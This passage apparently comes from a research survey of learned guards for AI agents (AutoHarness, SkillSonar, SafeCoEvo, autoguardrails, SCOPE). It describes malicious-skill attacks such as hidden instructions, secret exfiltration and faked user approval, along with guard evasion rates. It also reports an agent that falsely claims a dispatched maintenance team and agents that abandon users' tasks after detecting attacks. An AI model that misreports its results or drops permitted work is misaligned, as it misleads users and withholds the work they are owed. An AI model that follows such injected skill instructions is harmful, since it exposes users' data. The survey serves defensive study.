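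Rewards offer only indirect evidence about false alarms. A checker that rejected many good moves would probably lower the agent's reward, and the average reward rose. But in the game Bandit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.398 without the checker and 0.208 with it. False alarms could explain the drop. Chance could too, since each score comes from only 20 matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.201 without a checker.

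Learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because a person who rejects an apple without tasting it never finds out whether it was good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses the formal model, in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the correct answer only after predicting 1. For a guard, 1 means "allow". A guard that learns only from executed actions gets feedback on its misses but not its false alarms, so its corrections tend to make it stricter.

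Accurate learning is possible even with one-sided feedback. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm that occasionally "tastes" a randomly chosen apple that it would otherwise reject. Suppose a checker accepts 9,000 legal moves and rejects 1,000 moves, and the researchers play 50 of the rejected moves, chosen at random. If 10 turn out to be legal, about 200 of the 1,000 were probably false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 2% (200 of 9,200 legal moves). In a game, this experiment would lose at most a few matches. If the agent has shell access, one of the 50 commands might delete the user's home directory (`rm -rf ~/`).

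Researchers in automated planning have studied the opposite approach, in which a guard starts out strict and becomes more permissive. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) describes an algorithm that uses recorded runs to learn when each action can be applied. The learned model is conservative and may forbid actions that would work. More runs make this rarer, because a run that contains a wrongly forbidden action rules out the model that forbids it. If 5% of runs contain an action that a particular model wrongly forbids, the chance that 100 runs fail to rule out that model is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. For an agent guard, this approach would require recorded runs in which every action was known to be safe.

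### When the environment cannot label an action as unsafe

If AutoHarness treated every command that a shell runs successfully as legal, its checker would reject misspelled commands but accept `rm -rf ~/`, which deletes the user's home directory.

People could supply the labels instead, but the search uses many of them. If each of the ten parallel runs lasted the full 1,000 steps, one iteration would use 10,000 labels, and 14.5 iterations would use 145,000. At ten seconds per label, that would take one person about 400 hours. AutoSpec's entire data set for code had only 191 labelled traces.

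Unlike feedback from executed actions, the labels in a fixed set of traces are available whether a candidate guard allows or blocks an action, so a search can count both misses and false alarms, as AutoSpec's does. A search like AutoHarness's could do the same by testing `is_legal_action` on actions labelled safe or unsafe and including both kinds of error in the score.

Another option is to run the agent on a disposable copy of a computer and automatically check for particular kinds of damage, such as files missing from the home directory. This lets developers run dangerous commands safely and collect labels without a person reviewing each one. But someone has to decide in advance which changes count as damage.

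## SkillSonar: tree search over a guard's written instructions

Yang and colleagues apply tree search to a guard called SkillSonar. It is a skill, a set of written instructions that the agent loads and applies to its own actions. SkillSonar cannot reject anything by itself, unlike the code AutoHarness produces, which rejects a move before the agent can play it. Each step of the search edits a candidate version of the instructions. The labels come from a judge model's assessments of the agent's test runs.

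### How an agent applies the guard

SkillSonar is meant to protect agents from malicious skills. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some project files, and the skill that the agent loads for this task also tells it to copy an unrelated private file. SkillSonar instructs the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's request and assign it a risk level:

| Level | Actions | What the agent should do |
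|---|---|---|
| R0 | Routine steps that the task clearly requires | Proceed |
| R1 | Narrow reads or edits within the task | Proceed after stating or narrowing the scope |
| R2 | Broad file changes, access to sensitive data, sending data | Justify the action, reduce its scope and, if it affects sensitive data, stored state or outside accounts, ask the user |
| R3 | Actions clearly outside the task, or typical of an attack | Do not proceed, and find a safer way to complete the task |

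Reading the project files is at most R1, while copying the private file is R3. The agent should therefore leave the private file alone and still write the summary.

Nothing enforces this decision. Yang published a version of the guard, *SKILL Sonar*, before the paper appeared. That release contains documents but no code. It describes its guards as advisory and leaves the final decision to the user. ClawHub's security review of the release, also titled *SKILL Sonar* (2026), notes that it may lead to extra warnings, confirmations and refusals.

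A guard of this kind can miss an attack because its text does not cover the danger, or because the agent skips the text or misapplies it. Better wording can fix gaps in coverage, but it can only make the agent's mistakes less likely.

### The attacks and the harmless tasks

Yang and colleagues built their data set, SCOPE-R, from 15 tasks in an existing benchmark. They wrote a harmless skill for each task and defined 21 kinds of attack. For each pair of task and attack, an attacking agent edited the skill, a second agent used the edited skill to carry out the task, and a judge checked whether the harmful behaviour occurred. If it didn't, the attacker received feedback and tried again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Of the 315 pairs, 206 produced a successful attack and went into the data set.

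The 21 kinds of attack form six families, and the search used 95 cases from four of them. The two held-out families, with 59 cases, are Capability Control (such as faking the user's approval) and Privacy & Data Flow (such as sending secrets to an outsider).

There are also 43 harmless tasks, 11 for the search and 32 for the final test, but the agent has no task skill loaded in any of them. The tests therefore do not show how often SkillSonar interferes with a legitimate skill, such as one that has to read a password to log in to the user's own database. False alarms on such skills would probably annoy users most, because the guard exists to judge the instructions in skills.

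### One round of the search

Game programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search to choose moves in games with too many possible sequences of moves to examine. The method selects a promising node in a tree, adds new nodes below it, estimates their value with trial runs, and passes the results back up the tree to guide the next selection. In SkillSonar's search, a node is one version of the guard's text, and a trial run is an agent attempting a task with that version installed.

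Because these runs are expensive, the search uses two separate sets of cases. Every new version gets a cheap evaluation, and only the versions that the search selects get a full evaluation on the other set. One round works as follows:

1. Among the versions without a full evaluation, select the one with the highest upper-confidence value, explained below.
2. Run it on the full set and have the judge explain each result.
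3. Give a language model the text and the explanations, and have it write three revised versions.
4. Run the new versions on the cheap set and update the statistics in the tree.

The explanations make the edits specific. When an attack succeeds, the judge records whether the agent failed to read the guard, read it but didn't recognise the danger, or recognised the danger but followed the instructions incorrectly. For harmless tasks, a grader describes any loss of quality or needless friction. The model that rewrites the guard is told to make small changes that address the successful attacks and to keep what already worked.

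The search ends after ten full evaluations, or earlier if a version reaches an attack success rate of 5% or less. It then returns the version that scored best in a full evaluation. Yang and colleagues report about 31 versions, which matches the original plus three revisions after each of the ten full evaluations, so about two-thirds of the versions never get a full evaluation.

### The upper-confidence formula

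A search that always picks the highest cheap score may keep refining a version that was merely lucky. The upper-confidence formula adds a bonus to the scores of versions about which the search knows less. For a version *v* with parent *p*,

UCT(*v*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *n*(*v*))

*Q*(*v*) is the average score of *v* in low-compute evaluations, *n*(*v*) is the number of those evaluations, and *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to its parent, including visits to all of the parent's descendants. Yang and colleagues set *c* to 0.7. In games, the program usually tries each move many times, so *n*(*v*) grows and the bonus shrinks. Four evaluations instead of one would halve the bonus.

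For a small example, suppose the original guard has three revisions, A, B and C, with cheap scores of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.70. Their bonuses are equal, so the search selects A and creates A1, A2 and A3. If each cheap evaluation counts as one visit, the original guard now has six visits and A has four:

| Version | Cheap score | Visits to parent | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.76 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
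| C | 0.70 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.64 |
| A1 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| A3 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.60 |

The search goes back to B, although A1 has a much higher score. After it creates three revisions of B, the original guard has nine visits and C's total rises to 1.74. The search will then select C, the worst version so far, unless one of B's revisions scores above 0.91.

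This happens because the published procedure gives each version only one quick evaluation, so *n*(*v*) is always 1. The bonus then depends only on the parent's visit count, so it is largest for versions near the top of the tree, whose parents have the most visits. Followed literally, the procedure would use most of its ten full evaluations on guards one or two revisions away from the original. The researchers' code may count visits differently.

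### A score that puts safety first

The search rates each version with a single number:

*s* = (1 − ASR) + ε(λ₁*U*₁ + λ₂*U*₂ − λ₃*C* − λ₄*K*)

ASR is the attack success rate. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are task utility on harmless tasks and on attacked ones, *C* is the number of times the agent asks for confirmation, and *K* is the number of tokens used, which are the units of text that a model processes. The λs are weights, and ε is a small number that makes everything in the brackets count for less than safety. If ε were 0.05 and λ₂ were 1, a version would have to gain 20 percentage points of utility on attacked tasks to offset a rise of one percentage point in the attack success rate.

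During the search, the attack success rate in full evaluations fell from 0.300 to 0.078 by the ninth round. This was still above the target of 0.05, so the search used its whole budget. The 0.078 figure is slightly too low, because the search chose the best of ten versions using the same cases on which it measured the rate. On new cases from the same families, the final guard's rate was 0.104.

These figures show that the guard improved during the search, but not how much the tree contributed. Neither the paper nor its appendices compare tree search with plain repeated refinement, in which a model would revise the latest guard ten times in a row. Repeated refinement could end up ten revisions from the original, while the tree probably stays close to it, so the two may well produce different guards. In Sharony and colleagues' tests on program repair, Thompson sampling did only modestly better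 than always refining the best program. Yang and colleagues also don't report how the original guard performs on the final test cases, so it is unknown how much any kind of search improved the guard's performance on new attacks.

### Results with three models

The main test compares SkillSonar with four alternatives in Claude Code. The first is no guard, and the second is a paragraph of safety advice in the agent's standing instructions. The third is a permission setting called AcceptEdits, which in this test asked for confirmation before file edits and tool calls. The fourth adds an allowlist to that setting, so Python programs and a few basic commands can run without confirmation.

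The search used only GLM-5 as the agent's model. Yang and colleagues used the finished guard unchanged with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In the table, "seen" refers to new cases from the four families in the search, and "held out" refers to cases from the other two families.

| Model | Guard | Attack success, seen | Attack success, held out | Utility, seen | Utility, held out | Tokens per run (thousands) |
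|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | None | 0.482 | 0.606 | 0.811 | 0.839 | 179 |
| GLM-5 | Safety advice | 0.414 | 0.489 | 0.783 | 0.807 | 176 |
| GLM-5 | Permission prompts | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 195 |
| GLM-5 | Prompts with allowlist | 0.460 | 0.610 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 198 |
| GLM-5 | SkillSonar | 0.104 | 0.115 | 0.779 | 0.715 | 190 |
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.481 | 0.707 | 0.764 | 0.737 | 180 |
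| Haiku 4.5 | Safety advice | 0.451 | 0.508 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 161 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Permission prompts | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.577 | 147 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Prompts with allowlist | 0.442 | 0.586 | 0.766 | 0.753 | 200 |
| Haiku 4.5 | SkillSonar | 0.096 | 0.254 | 0.730 | 0.750 | 208 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.731 | 0.766 | 272 |
| GPT-5.4 | Safety advice | 0.275 | 0.263 | 0.611 | 0.635 | 227 |
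| GPT-5.4 | Permission prompts | 0.135 | 0.103 | 0.363 | 0.258 | 174 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompts with allowlist | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 266 |
| GPT-5.4 | SkillSonar | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 176 |

The GLM-5 figures are averages over ten runs, and the others are single estimates. Utility here is the agent's score on the user's task while a malicious skill is loaded. Attack success is only a proxy for the guard's miss rate.

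SkillSonar stopped most attacks with every model. With GLM-5 on the seen families, it let through about five of 52 attacks per run, compared with 25 without a guard, and reduced utility only slightly. The allowlist barely helped, probably because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

The comparison with strict permission prompts is more mixed. On the held-out families with GLM-5, the prompts matched SkillSonar's utility of 0.715 and let fewer attacks succeed, 0.073 against 0.115. That difference is two or three attacks out of 59, but larger than the variation between runs would explain. The tie in utility is less certain, because SkillSonar's utility varied widely between runs and the same guard averaged 0.789 on these cases in a separate set of five runs.

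With Haiku 4.5 on the held-out families, SkillSonar let through about 15 of the 59 attacks, while the permission prompts let through about three. Utility was higher with SkillSonar, at 0.750 compared with 0.577 for the prompts.

SkillSonar was safest with GPT-5.4, which also lost the most utility. Its utility on the seen families fell by more than a quarter, from 0.731 to 0.533. On harmless tasks it fell only from 0.793 to 0.724, so most of the loss occurs when a malicious skill is present. GPT-5.4 may abandon more of the user's task than necessary once it has recognised an attack, as Claude Code often did with Dai and Wang's rules. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 lost no utility on harmless tasks.

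The results for the permission prompts also depend on how the tests handle confirmation. The test software answers every request with the same fixed reply. Real users approve most prompts, including many dangerous ones, so they would probably complete more tasks and allow more attacks.

A written guard's effectiveness depends on the model that applies it. GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 used identical instructions, yet attacks from the seen families succeeded five times as often with GLM-5. With a fourth model, Kimi-K2.6, the success rate fell only from 0.417 to 0.199. A second search, which used Kimi-K2.6, produced a guard that was about as safe as GLM-5's own when run with GLM-5 (0.112 against 0.104) and safer when run with Haiku 4.5 (0.059 against 0.096). The edits are therefore not specific to one model, but a developer would have to repeat the tests each time they changed models.

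The software that runs the agent also affects the results. In OpenClaw, another program for running agents, attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time with SkillSonar and about half the time or more without it. The guard also raised token use there by 30% with GLM-5 and 75% with Haiku 4.5.

### Were the held-out families new to the guard?

Yang and colleagues also published the attack success rates for each family with GLM-5, averaged over five runs:

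| Family | Example of an attack | Used in the search | No guard | SkillSonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource & Reliability | Endless retries | Yes | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Execution Safety | Downloading and running code | Yes | 48.6% | 5.7% |
| Specification Integrity | Hidden instructions | Yes | 41.2% | 5.9% |
| Operational Side Effects | Unwanted changes to a calendar | Yes | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| Privacy & Data Flow | Sending secrets to an outsider | No | 67.7% | 6.2% |
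| Capability Control | Faking the user's approval | No | 59.4% | 14.5% |

The largest improvement is in Privacy & Data Flow, a family the search never encountered. The paper suggests that the search found general principles, but the original guard's policy may already have covered the held-out families. The published policy includes covert data theft, unauthorised access to credentials, fake approval records and the suppression of confirmations among its examples of R3 actions, and all four belong to those families. The search had no such cases to learn from, so the examples most likely come from the people who wrote the original guard. The held-out test would then mainly show how well an agent follows a policy written with these dangers in mind. Testing the original guard on the same 59 cases would settle the question.

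### Results outside the data set

Yang and colleagues ran the finished guard on two benchmarks that other researchers had built. On SkillSafetyBench, which hides attacks in skills and their accompanying files, SkillSonar lowered the attack success rate from 93.3% to 52.9%, still far higher than in Yang and colleagues' own data. Safety advice lowered the rate to 83.3%, and permission prompts with the allowlist lowered it to 64.3%. The strict permission prompts repeatedly ran out of time and have no score. On the safety tasks of WildClawBench, which involve longer pieces of work, SkillSonar raised the safety score from 38% to 54%, while the best alternative reached 45%.

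The paper also compares SkillSonar with AgentSpec, which Yang and colleagues adapted to Claude Code, and with TS-Guard, a separate model that judges every tool call. Both guards check each action from outside the agent.

| Guard (GLM-5) | Attack success, seen | Attack success, held out | Utility on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | not given | 0.757 |
| AgentSpec | 0.294 | 0.576 | 0.642 |
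| TS-Guard | 0.412 | 0.492 | 0.703 |
| SkillSonar | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.767 |

AgentSpec's result depends on the rules as well as the language they are written in, and these rules did little against the held-out families. AgentSpec also had no search to repair its rules, whereas SkillSonar had learned from 95 attacks by the same attacking agent. The figures for AgentSpec and TS-Guard come from a single run.

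When attackers had three rounds to adapt their skills to the finished guard, they succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% against an agent without a guard.

### Requiring the agent to consult the guard

An agent normally loads a skill because the skill's description fits the task. A safety skill is only slightly relevant to each task, so the agent tends to overlook it. Yang and colleagues therefore began every task in their main tests with an instruction to call SkillSonar first and follow its decision.

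Much of the protection depends on this instruction. Adding it lowered the attack success rate from 0.400 to 0.104 on the seen families and from 0.582 to 0.109 on the held-out ones. The rate on the held-out families without any guard was 0.606, so a guard that the agent was free to ignore gave almost no protection there. The instruction did not reduce utility on harmless tasks.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues copied the guard's rules into the agent's standing instructions, where the agent always had them in view. Attack success was 0.353 on the seen families and 0.437 on the held-out ones, much higher than with the skill. They attribute the difference to the skill format, but in their other experiment the skill did worse than the copied rules on both sets of families when the agent was not instructed to consult it. The format seems to help only when the agent has an explicit order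 to open the guard and obey it. A fairer comparison would add a similar order to the copied rules, such as "check every action against the rules above before taking it".

The search could not have found this, because it edits only the guard's text and every version runs with the same instruction before the task. Developers who search over written guards should therefore first check that the agent reads them.

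### SafeCoEvo: revising the instructions after every task

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises a guard's text while the agent is in use, without returning to old tasks. After each task, a language model reads the trace and a verdict on whether the outcome was safe and successful. It can then edit five kinds of file: general safety instructions, lessons from past tasks, step-by-step procedures, limits on what the agent may do, and a policy for interpreting a separate classifier's warnings.

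In one published example, a user asks the agent to deal with power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. The available data list only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent notes that it does not know which sector the user means, sends a maintenance team to Sector 1 anyway, and reports success even though a final check shows that no team is on its way. The editing model adds two lessons, that the agent should not change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear and that it should report the results of its checks.

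SafeCoEvo's classifier only warns the agent, which decides how to respond. The editing model's instructions forbid it to introduce automatic blocking, or to change the warning policy because of a single miss or false alarm. AutoSpec, in contrast, will add a rule because of one trace if F1 rises. Cheng and colleagues' instructions are not entirely consistent, since another passage says the classifier's decisions determine what may run. A single failure can still change the agent's behaviour through the file of lessons, as it did in the power-cut example.

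SafeCoEvo applies an edit to the next task once software has checked that the edit has the right structure. It does not compare rival versions or test whether the edit reduces errors, so a harmful lesson can remain until a later failure leads the model to correct it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on a sequence of 1,024 tasks. With fixed instructions and a fixed classifier, 28.4% of the tasks had an unsafe outcome. Revising the instructions reduced this to 18.0% and raised the share of tasks completed from 43.8% to 75.2%. Retraining the classifier halfway through, with a reward that penalised misses more than false alarms, cut unsafe outcomes to 14.0%. On a separate benchmark, the retrained classifier's miss rate fell from 27.3% to 24.5%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 10.4% to 11.7%.

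The results on 300 held-out tasks differ sharply between two kinds of danger:

| Held-out tasks | Instructions | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with an attacker | Fixed | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 with an attacker | Revised | 0% | 86.5% |
| 100 without an attacker | Fixed | 17.0% | 73.0% |
| 100 without an attacker | Revised | 23.0% | 67.0% |

Against attackers, the revised instructions eliminated unsafe outcomes and let the agent finish most of its work. On the other tasks, safety and task completion both got slightly worse. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain those losses, but there is no sign that the lessons helped there. Attacks probably resemble one another more than accidents do, so a lesson from one attack is more likely to apply to the next.

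### Santander's policy loop

The Spanish bank Santander has published a simpler tool called autoguardrails, designed for organisations that cannot retrain the model they use and so have to rely on the written policy around it. It tests how a model responds to prompts, so it does not check an agent's actions.

Only the policy file changes between runs. The test cases and the judge's instructions stay fixed, and a log records every attempt. The tool in effect runs a greedy search, keeping a new policy if the attack success rate falls and the share of harmless requests that pass drops by no more than two percentage points. In the commands Santander shows, the user edits the policy, so only the testing and record-keeping are automatic unless the user has a model write the edits.

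The two-point limit on lost requests prevents the tool from moving in one step to a policy that refuses everything, but it may not prevent a gradual decline. If the tool compares each policy with the last one it accepted, ten accepted edits could block up to 20% of harmless requests that used to pass. A fixed minimum pass rate would rule this out. Santander describes one as part of the goal, but its published rule for accepting a policy includes only the two-point limit.

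Santander reports no results, so there is no evidence yet of how much the tool improves a policy. The bank encourages users to substitute attacks from their own field and add each new failure as a test case, but users would still need held-out cases for a final score.

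## SCOPE: turning a written policy into a program of small judgments

SkillSonar gives the agent a whole policy to interpret, and its results vary widely with the model used. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) instead breaks a policy into narrow questions that a cheap model can answer, and leaves the counting, extraction and logic to Python code. It searches for the questions and the code together, and it can write new predicates, whereas AutoSpec only recombines predicates that people have supplied.

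Both authors work at Plurai, whose AWS Marketplace listing offers software for simulating and evaluating agents and advertises real-time guardrails. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results, although they have published their data sets.

### A policy with one exception and one count

Suppose a company gives its email agent this policy: "Do not send anyone more than two emails in a session, unless they have asked for another." A program of the kind SCOPE produces might look like this:

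```
def evaluate(predict, trace):
    address = proposed_recipient(trace)
    if emails_sent_to(trace, address) < 2:
        return "allow"
    replies = messages_from(trace, address)
    if predict("asked_for_another", replies) == "yes":
        return "allow"
    return "block"
```

`proposed_recipient`, `emails_sent_to` and `messages_from` are extraction functions, ordinary Python that always returns the same result for the same trace. `asked_for_another` is a neural predicate, a plain-language question with a fixed set of answers, which a small model called the executor answers. The remaining lines are the combining code, which selects the text the executor reads and determines what follows from its answer.

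The executor never receives the policy, so each question has to make sense by itself. Here the question could be "Does the sender of these messages ask to receive another email? Answer yes or no." The code counts the emails and consults the executor only from the third one onwards. The executor may still misread a reply, but an engineer can then see which answer was wrong.

*Sapien* (2026) also uses Python policies that call a model to answer yes-or-no questions, but the answers can only narrow what the code already permits. If a malicious document tricks the model into answering "yes", the code's limits still apply, such as a limit of one email to one fixed address. SCOPE has no such restriction. In the example, a "yes" lifts the limit, so a recipient who could trick the executor could receive any number of emails. The guards in *NOMOS* (2026) avoid this risk because they make no model calls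 when they check an action.

### One round of the search

The search starts from a single question that contains the entire policy, and from a pool of cases that people have labelled, called the seed set here. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, analyses and rewrites the program. A round has four main steps:

1. The executor runs the program on every case in the pool. The software records each answer, the text that the executor read and the final label.
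2. An analyser takes each failure and works backwards from the correct label to find which answer would have had to be different. It then reads the text behind that answer and compares the failure with similar cases that the program got right.
3. The analyser recommends changes. It can suggest rewording, splitting, adding or removing a question, or rewriting an extraction function or the combining code.
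4. A second role, the decomposer, weighs these recommendations and writes the next program.

Two failures in the email example would need different repairs. In the first, a recipient asks for an invoice, the agent sends it as its second email, and then the agent proposes a third. The executor correctly returns "yes" because the messages it receives contain a request, but the guard therefore misses the violation. Rewording the question would not help. The combining code should pass on only the messages that arrived after the agent's last email.

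In the second failure, a recipient writes, "The attachment won't open, could you try again?" The executor answers "no", and the guard blocks a legitimate email. The text is right but the question is too narrow, so the decomposer should reword the question to cover requests to resend something.

The search splits questions that the executor cannot answer reliably, so programs for weaker executors contain more questions. In one of the paper's tasks, an intermediate program used a single question to check whether a message met five requirements. A search with GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest executor, produced a program with a separate question for each requirement.

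If recent rounds bring no improvement, the search goes back to the best earlier program. The decomposer then receives every set of changes to that program that has already failed, with an instruction to try something substantially different. The search stops after eight rounds, or sooner if a program labels 98% of the pool correctly. Mazza and Levi then choose the final program by its accuracy on the seed set.

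### Cases written to break the program

Two adversaries, also run by Opus 4.8, add new cases to the pool in every round of the search. They have the same role as the verifier in CEGIS, which returns counterexamples, but a model's reading of the policy replaces the formal specification.

The *local* adversary examines one question at a time, along with texts the executor has read to answer it. It looks for inputs where the question's wording departs from the policy. For the email program, it might write a reply such as "Don't email me again unless the price changes" to test whether the executor mistakes this for a request.

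The *systemic* adversary reads the whole program and looks for parts of the policy that the code omits or handles wrongly. An email addressed to two people would be a good test, because the example code looks up only one recipient.

A published example of a systemic case comes from a fitness-coaching task. An automated critic checks short messages against rules, including a one-sentence limit, and the program decides whether the critic was right. The adversary wrote a two-sentence message and had the critic reject it for containing three statements joined by semicolons. The rejection was correct, but the stated reason was false, and the policy counts a false reason as a fault in the critic. The program approved the critic's decision because it checked only that the message broke the one-sentence rule, not whether the stated reason was true.

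Each adversary gives its case an intended label and a justification. A teacher, also Opus 4.8, labels the case from the full policy without seeing that label or justification. The case enters the pool only if the two labels agree. The systemic adversary adds at most three cases per round and the local one at most one per question, so a program with seven questions gains at most ten cases per round.

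### The four tasks

| Task | What the program decides | Seed cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Whether the critic judged a fitness message correctly | 103 | 71 |
| Escalation | Whether a customer-service agent was right to pass, or not to pass, a conversation to a person | 85 | 286 |
| Plan | Whether an agent's research plan follows three rules | 82 | 81 |
| Tile-match | Which panels of a financial dashboard a user's message refers to | 39 | 124 |

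Escalation and Plan resemble the work of an agent guard because software could check the agent's reply or plan before it takes effect. Coaching audits another checker, and Tile-match has no unsafe outcome. None of the four programs judges a shell command or other tool call before it runs.

### Accuracy with three executors

Mazza and Levi compare SCOPE with two prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, which use the seed cases to improve a single prompt without dividing the task. They also test AFlow, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to programs that make several model calls. Each figure below is the average of nine tests, three for each of three separate searches.

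| Executor | Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Better prompt optimiser | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | AFlow | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Plain prompt | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Better prompt optimiser | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
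| GPT-5.4 mini | AFlow | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SCOPE | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain prompt | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Better prompt optimiser | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | AFlow | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SCOPE | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The Tile-match score is the number of panels in both the program's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number in either.

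Dividing the task helps weak models most. With GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE averages 0.83 over the four tasks, compared with 0.63 when the better prompt optimiser is chosen for each task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the averages are closer, at 0.93 and 0.89. On the Coaching task with this model, the search settled on a single question, so SCOPE was effectively just optimising a prompt.

AFlow did better than SCOPE on Escalation with the two smaller models. AFlow had the advantage that its prompts could make the model reason in writing before answering, whereas SCOPE's executor returned only a label.

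Some of the weaker scores are close to what guessing would score, which makes the improvements look larger. In 55 of the 124 Tile-match cases, the correct answer is that the message refers to no panel. A program that always gave that answer would score 0.44, higher than GPT-5.4 nano's score with a plain prompt.

Escalation shows why the combining code matters. The agent is right if it escalates when escalation is warranted and doesn't when it isn't. CheckEval and RLIE also divide a task into questions or rules, but CheckEval scores the share of "yes" answers and RLIE adds up weighted answers. No weighted sum of "warranted" and "escalated" can get all four combinations right, but one line of Python can check whether the two answers match. CheckEval and RLIE both scored 0.58 with GPT-5.4 nano. RLIE reached 0.92 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, probably because a stronger model can handle both conditions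 within one rule.

### The missing comparison with fine-tuned guards

*SCOPE* claims that fine-tuned guards, which are small models trained for one policy, get worse on policies with several interacting parts, but it tests no such guards. Mazza and Levi, who also wrote *SCOPE*, had trained guards of this kind six months earlier in *BARRED* (2026). They had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 labelled cases per policy and fine-tuned small models on them. On human-labelled tests, this raised GPT-4.1 nano's score from 0.52 to 0.96 on a rule about repeated requests and from 0.52 to 0.93 on research plans.

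Escalation and Plan are harder versions of those two tasks with different test cases, so the scores cannot be compared with SCOPE's, but they show that a fine-tuned guard can handle a rule that involves a count. Training one on SCOPE's seed and adversarial cases would have tested the claim directly.

### What the accuracy figures hide

Mazza and Levi don't report separate miss and false-alarm rates, but the number of test cases under each label limits how high they could be. With GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE's accuracy of 0.87 on Plan means about 10 or 11 errors in 81 cases, of which 41 are invalid plans and 40 are valid. The guard could therefore have let through up to 26% of the invalid plans, if every error was a miss, or blocked up to 26% of the valid ones, if every error was a false alarm.

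The structure of the Escalation program allows a better guess at its miss and false-alarm rates. The published version contains two questions, whether escalation was warranted and whether the agent escalated, and checks that the answers match. A single wrong answer always reverses the final label, producing a miss if the agent mishandled the conversation and a false alarm if it acted correctly. The test has 139 mishandled conversations and 147 correctly handled ones. If wrong answers are equally common in both groups, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are each about 18%.

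At these rates, if agents mishandled 5% of ordinary conversations, only 19% of the guard's flags would be correct. Accuracy on a balanced test also counts faulty reasoning as correct when two wrong answers in the same conversation cancel out and produce the right label.

### Cheap programs against expensive judges

Mazza and Levi took the programs they had found with GPT-5.4 nano and ran them unchanged on five open-weight models. They compared the results with two large reasoning models that read the full policy and judged each case directly. The table includes the two best open-weight models.

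| Guard | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE program run by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| SCOPE program run by Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The programs mostly transferred well. Compared with having the same models judge the whole task at once, they raised accuracy by an average of about 0.11 on Coaching, Escalation and Plan, and 0.33 on Tile-match. The only loss was on Plan, where Qwen3-235B scored 0.86 with the program and 0.90 without it. Accuracy still depended on which open-weight model answered the questions, ranging from 0.69 to 0.86 on Plan.

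Averaged over the tasks, the two cheap guards come within a few points of the large judges, although both judges are clearly ahead on Coaching. The large judges did not use the seed cases. Prompt optimisation alone raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.49 to 0.89 on Tile-match, so better prompts might also have improved GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a lot.

Judging with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 9 times as much as running the program on Coaching, 15 times as much on Plan, 46 times on Escalation, and 47 times on Tile-match. Much of the difference comes from the price of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens, about 13 times the $0.15 assumed for the program, and its written reasoning costs extra. On Coaching, the program makes several calls per case, which offset part of that saving. The comparison excludes the cost of the search, which runs Opus 4.8 for up to eight rounds.

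The programs were also more consistent. Over five runs on Tile-match, the answer changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases with the two cheap guards, 26% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% with GPT-5.5. Mazza and Levi attribute the consistency to dividing the task into questions. But the cheap models also ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the difference, and the paper gives no stability figures for the same models on the undivided task. Stable answers make errors reproducible, which helps engineers debug a guard but also lets an attacker who finds a miss repeat it.

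### Does the program fit the policy or the data?

Mazza and Levi's central claim is that SCOPE optimises a program against the policy itself, whereas other methods fit a fixed set of cases. To support this aim, the instructions to the analyser and the decomposer require every change to follow from a clause of the policy, and forbid adding a word or example only because it appeared in a case. However, the model may not follow these instructions, and the search still scores programs on cases.

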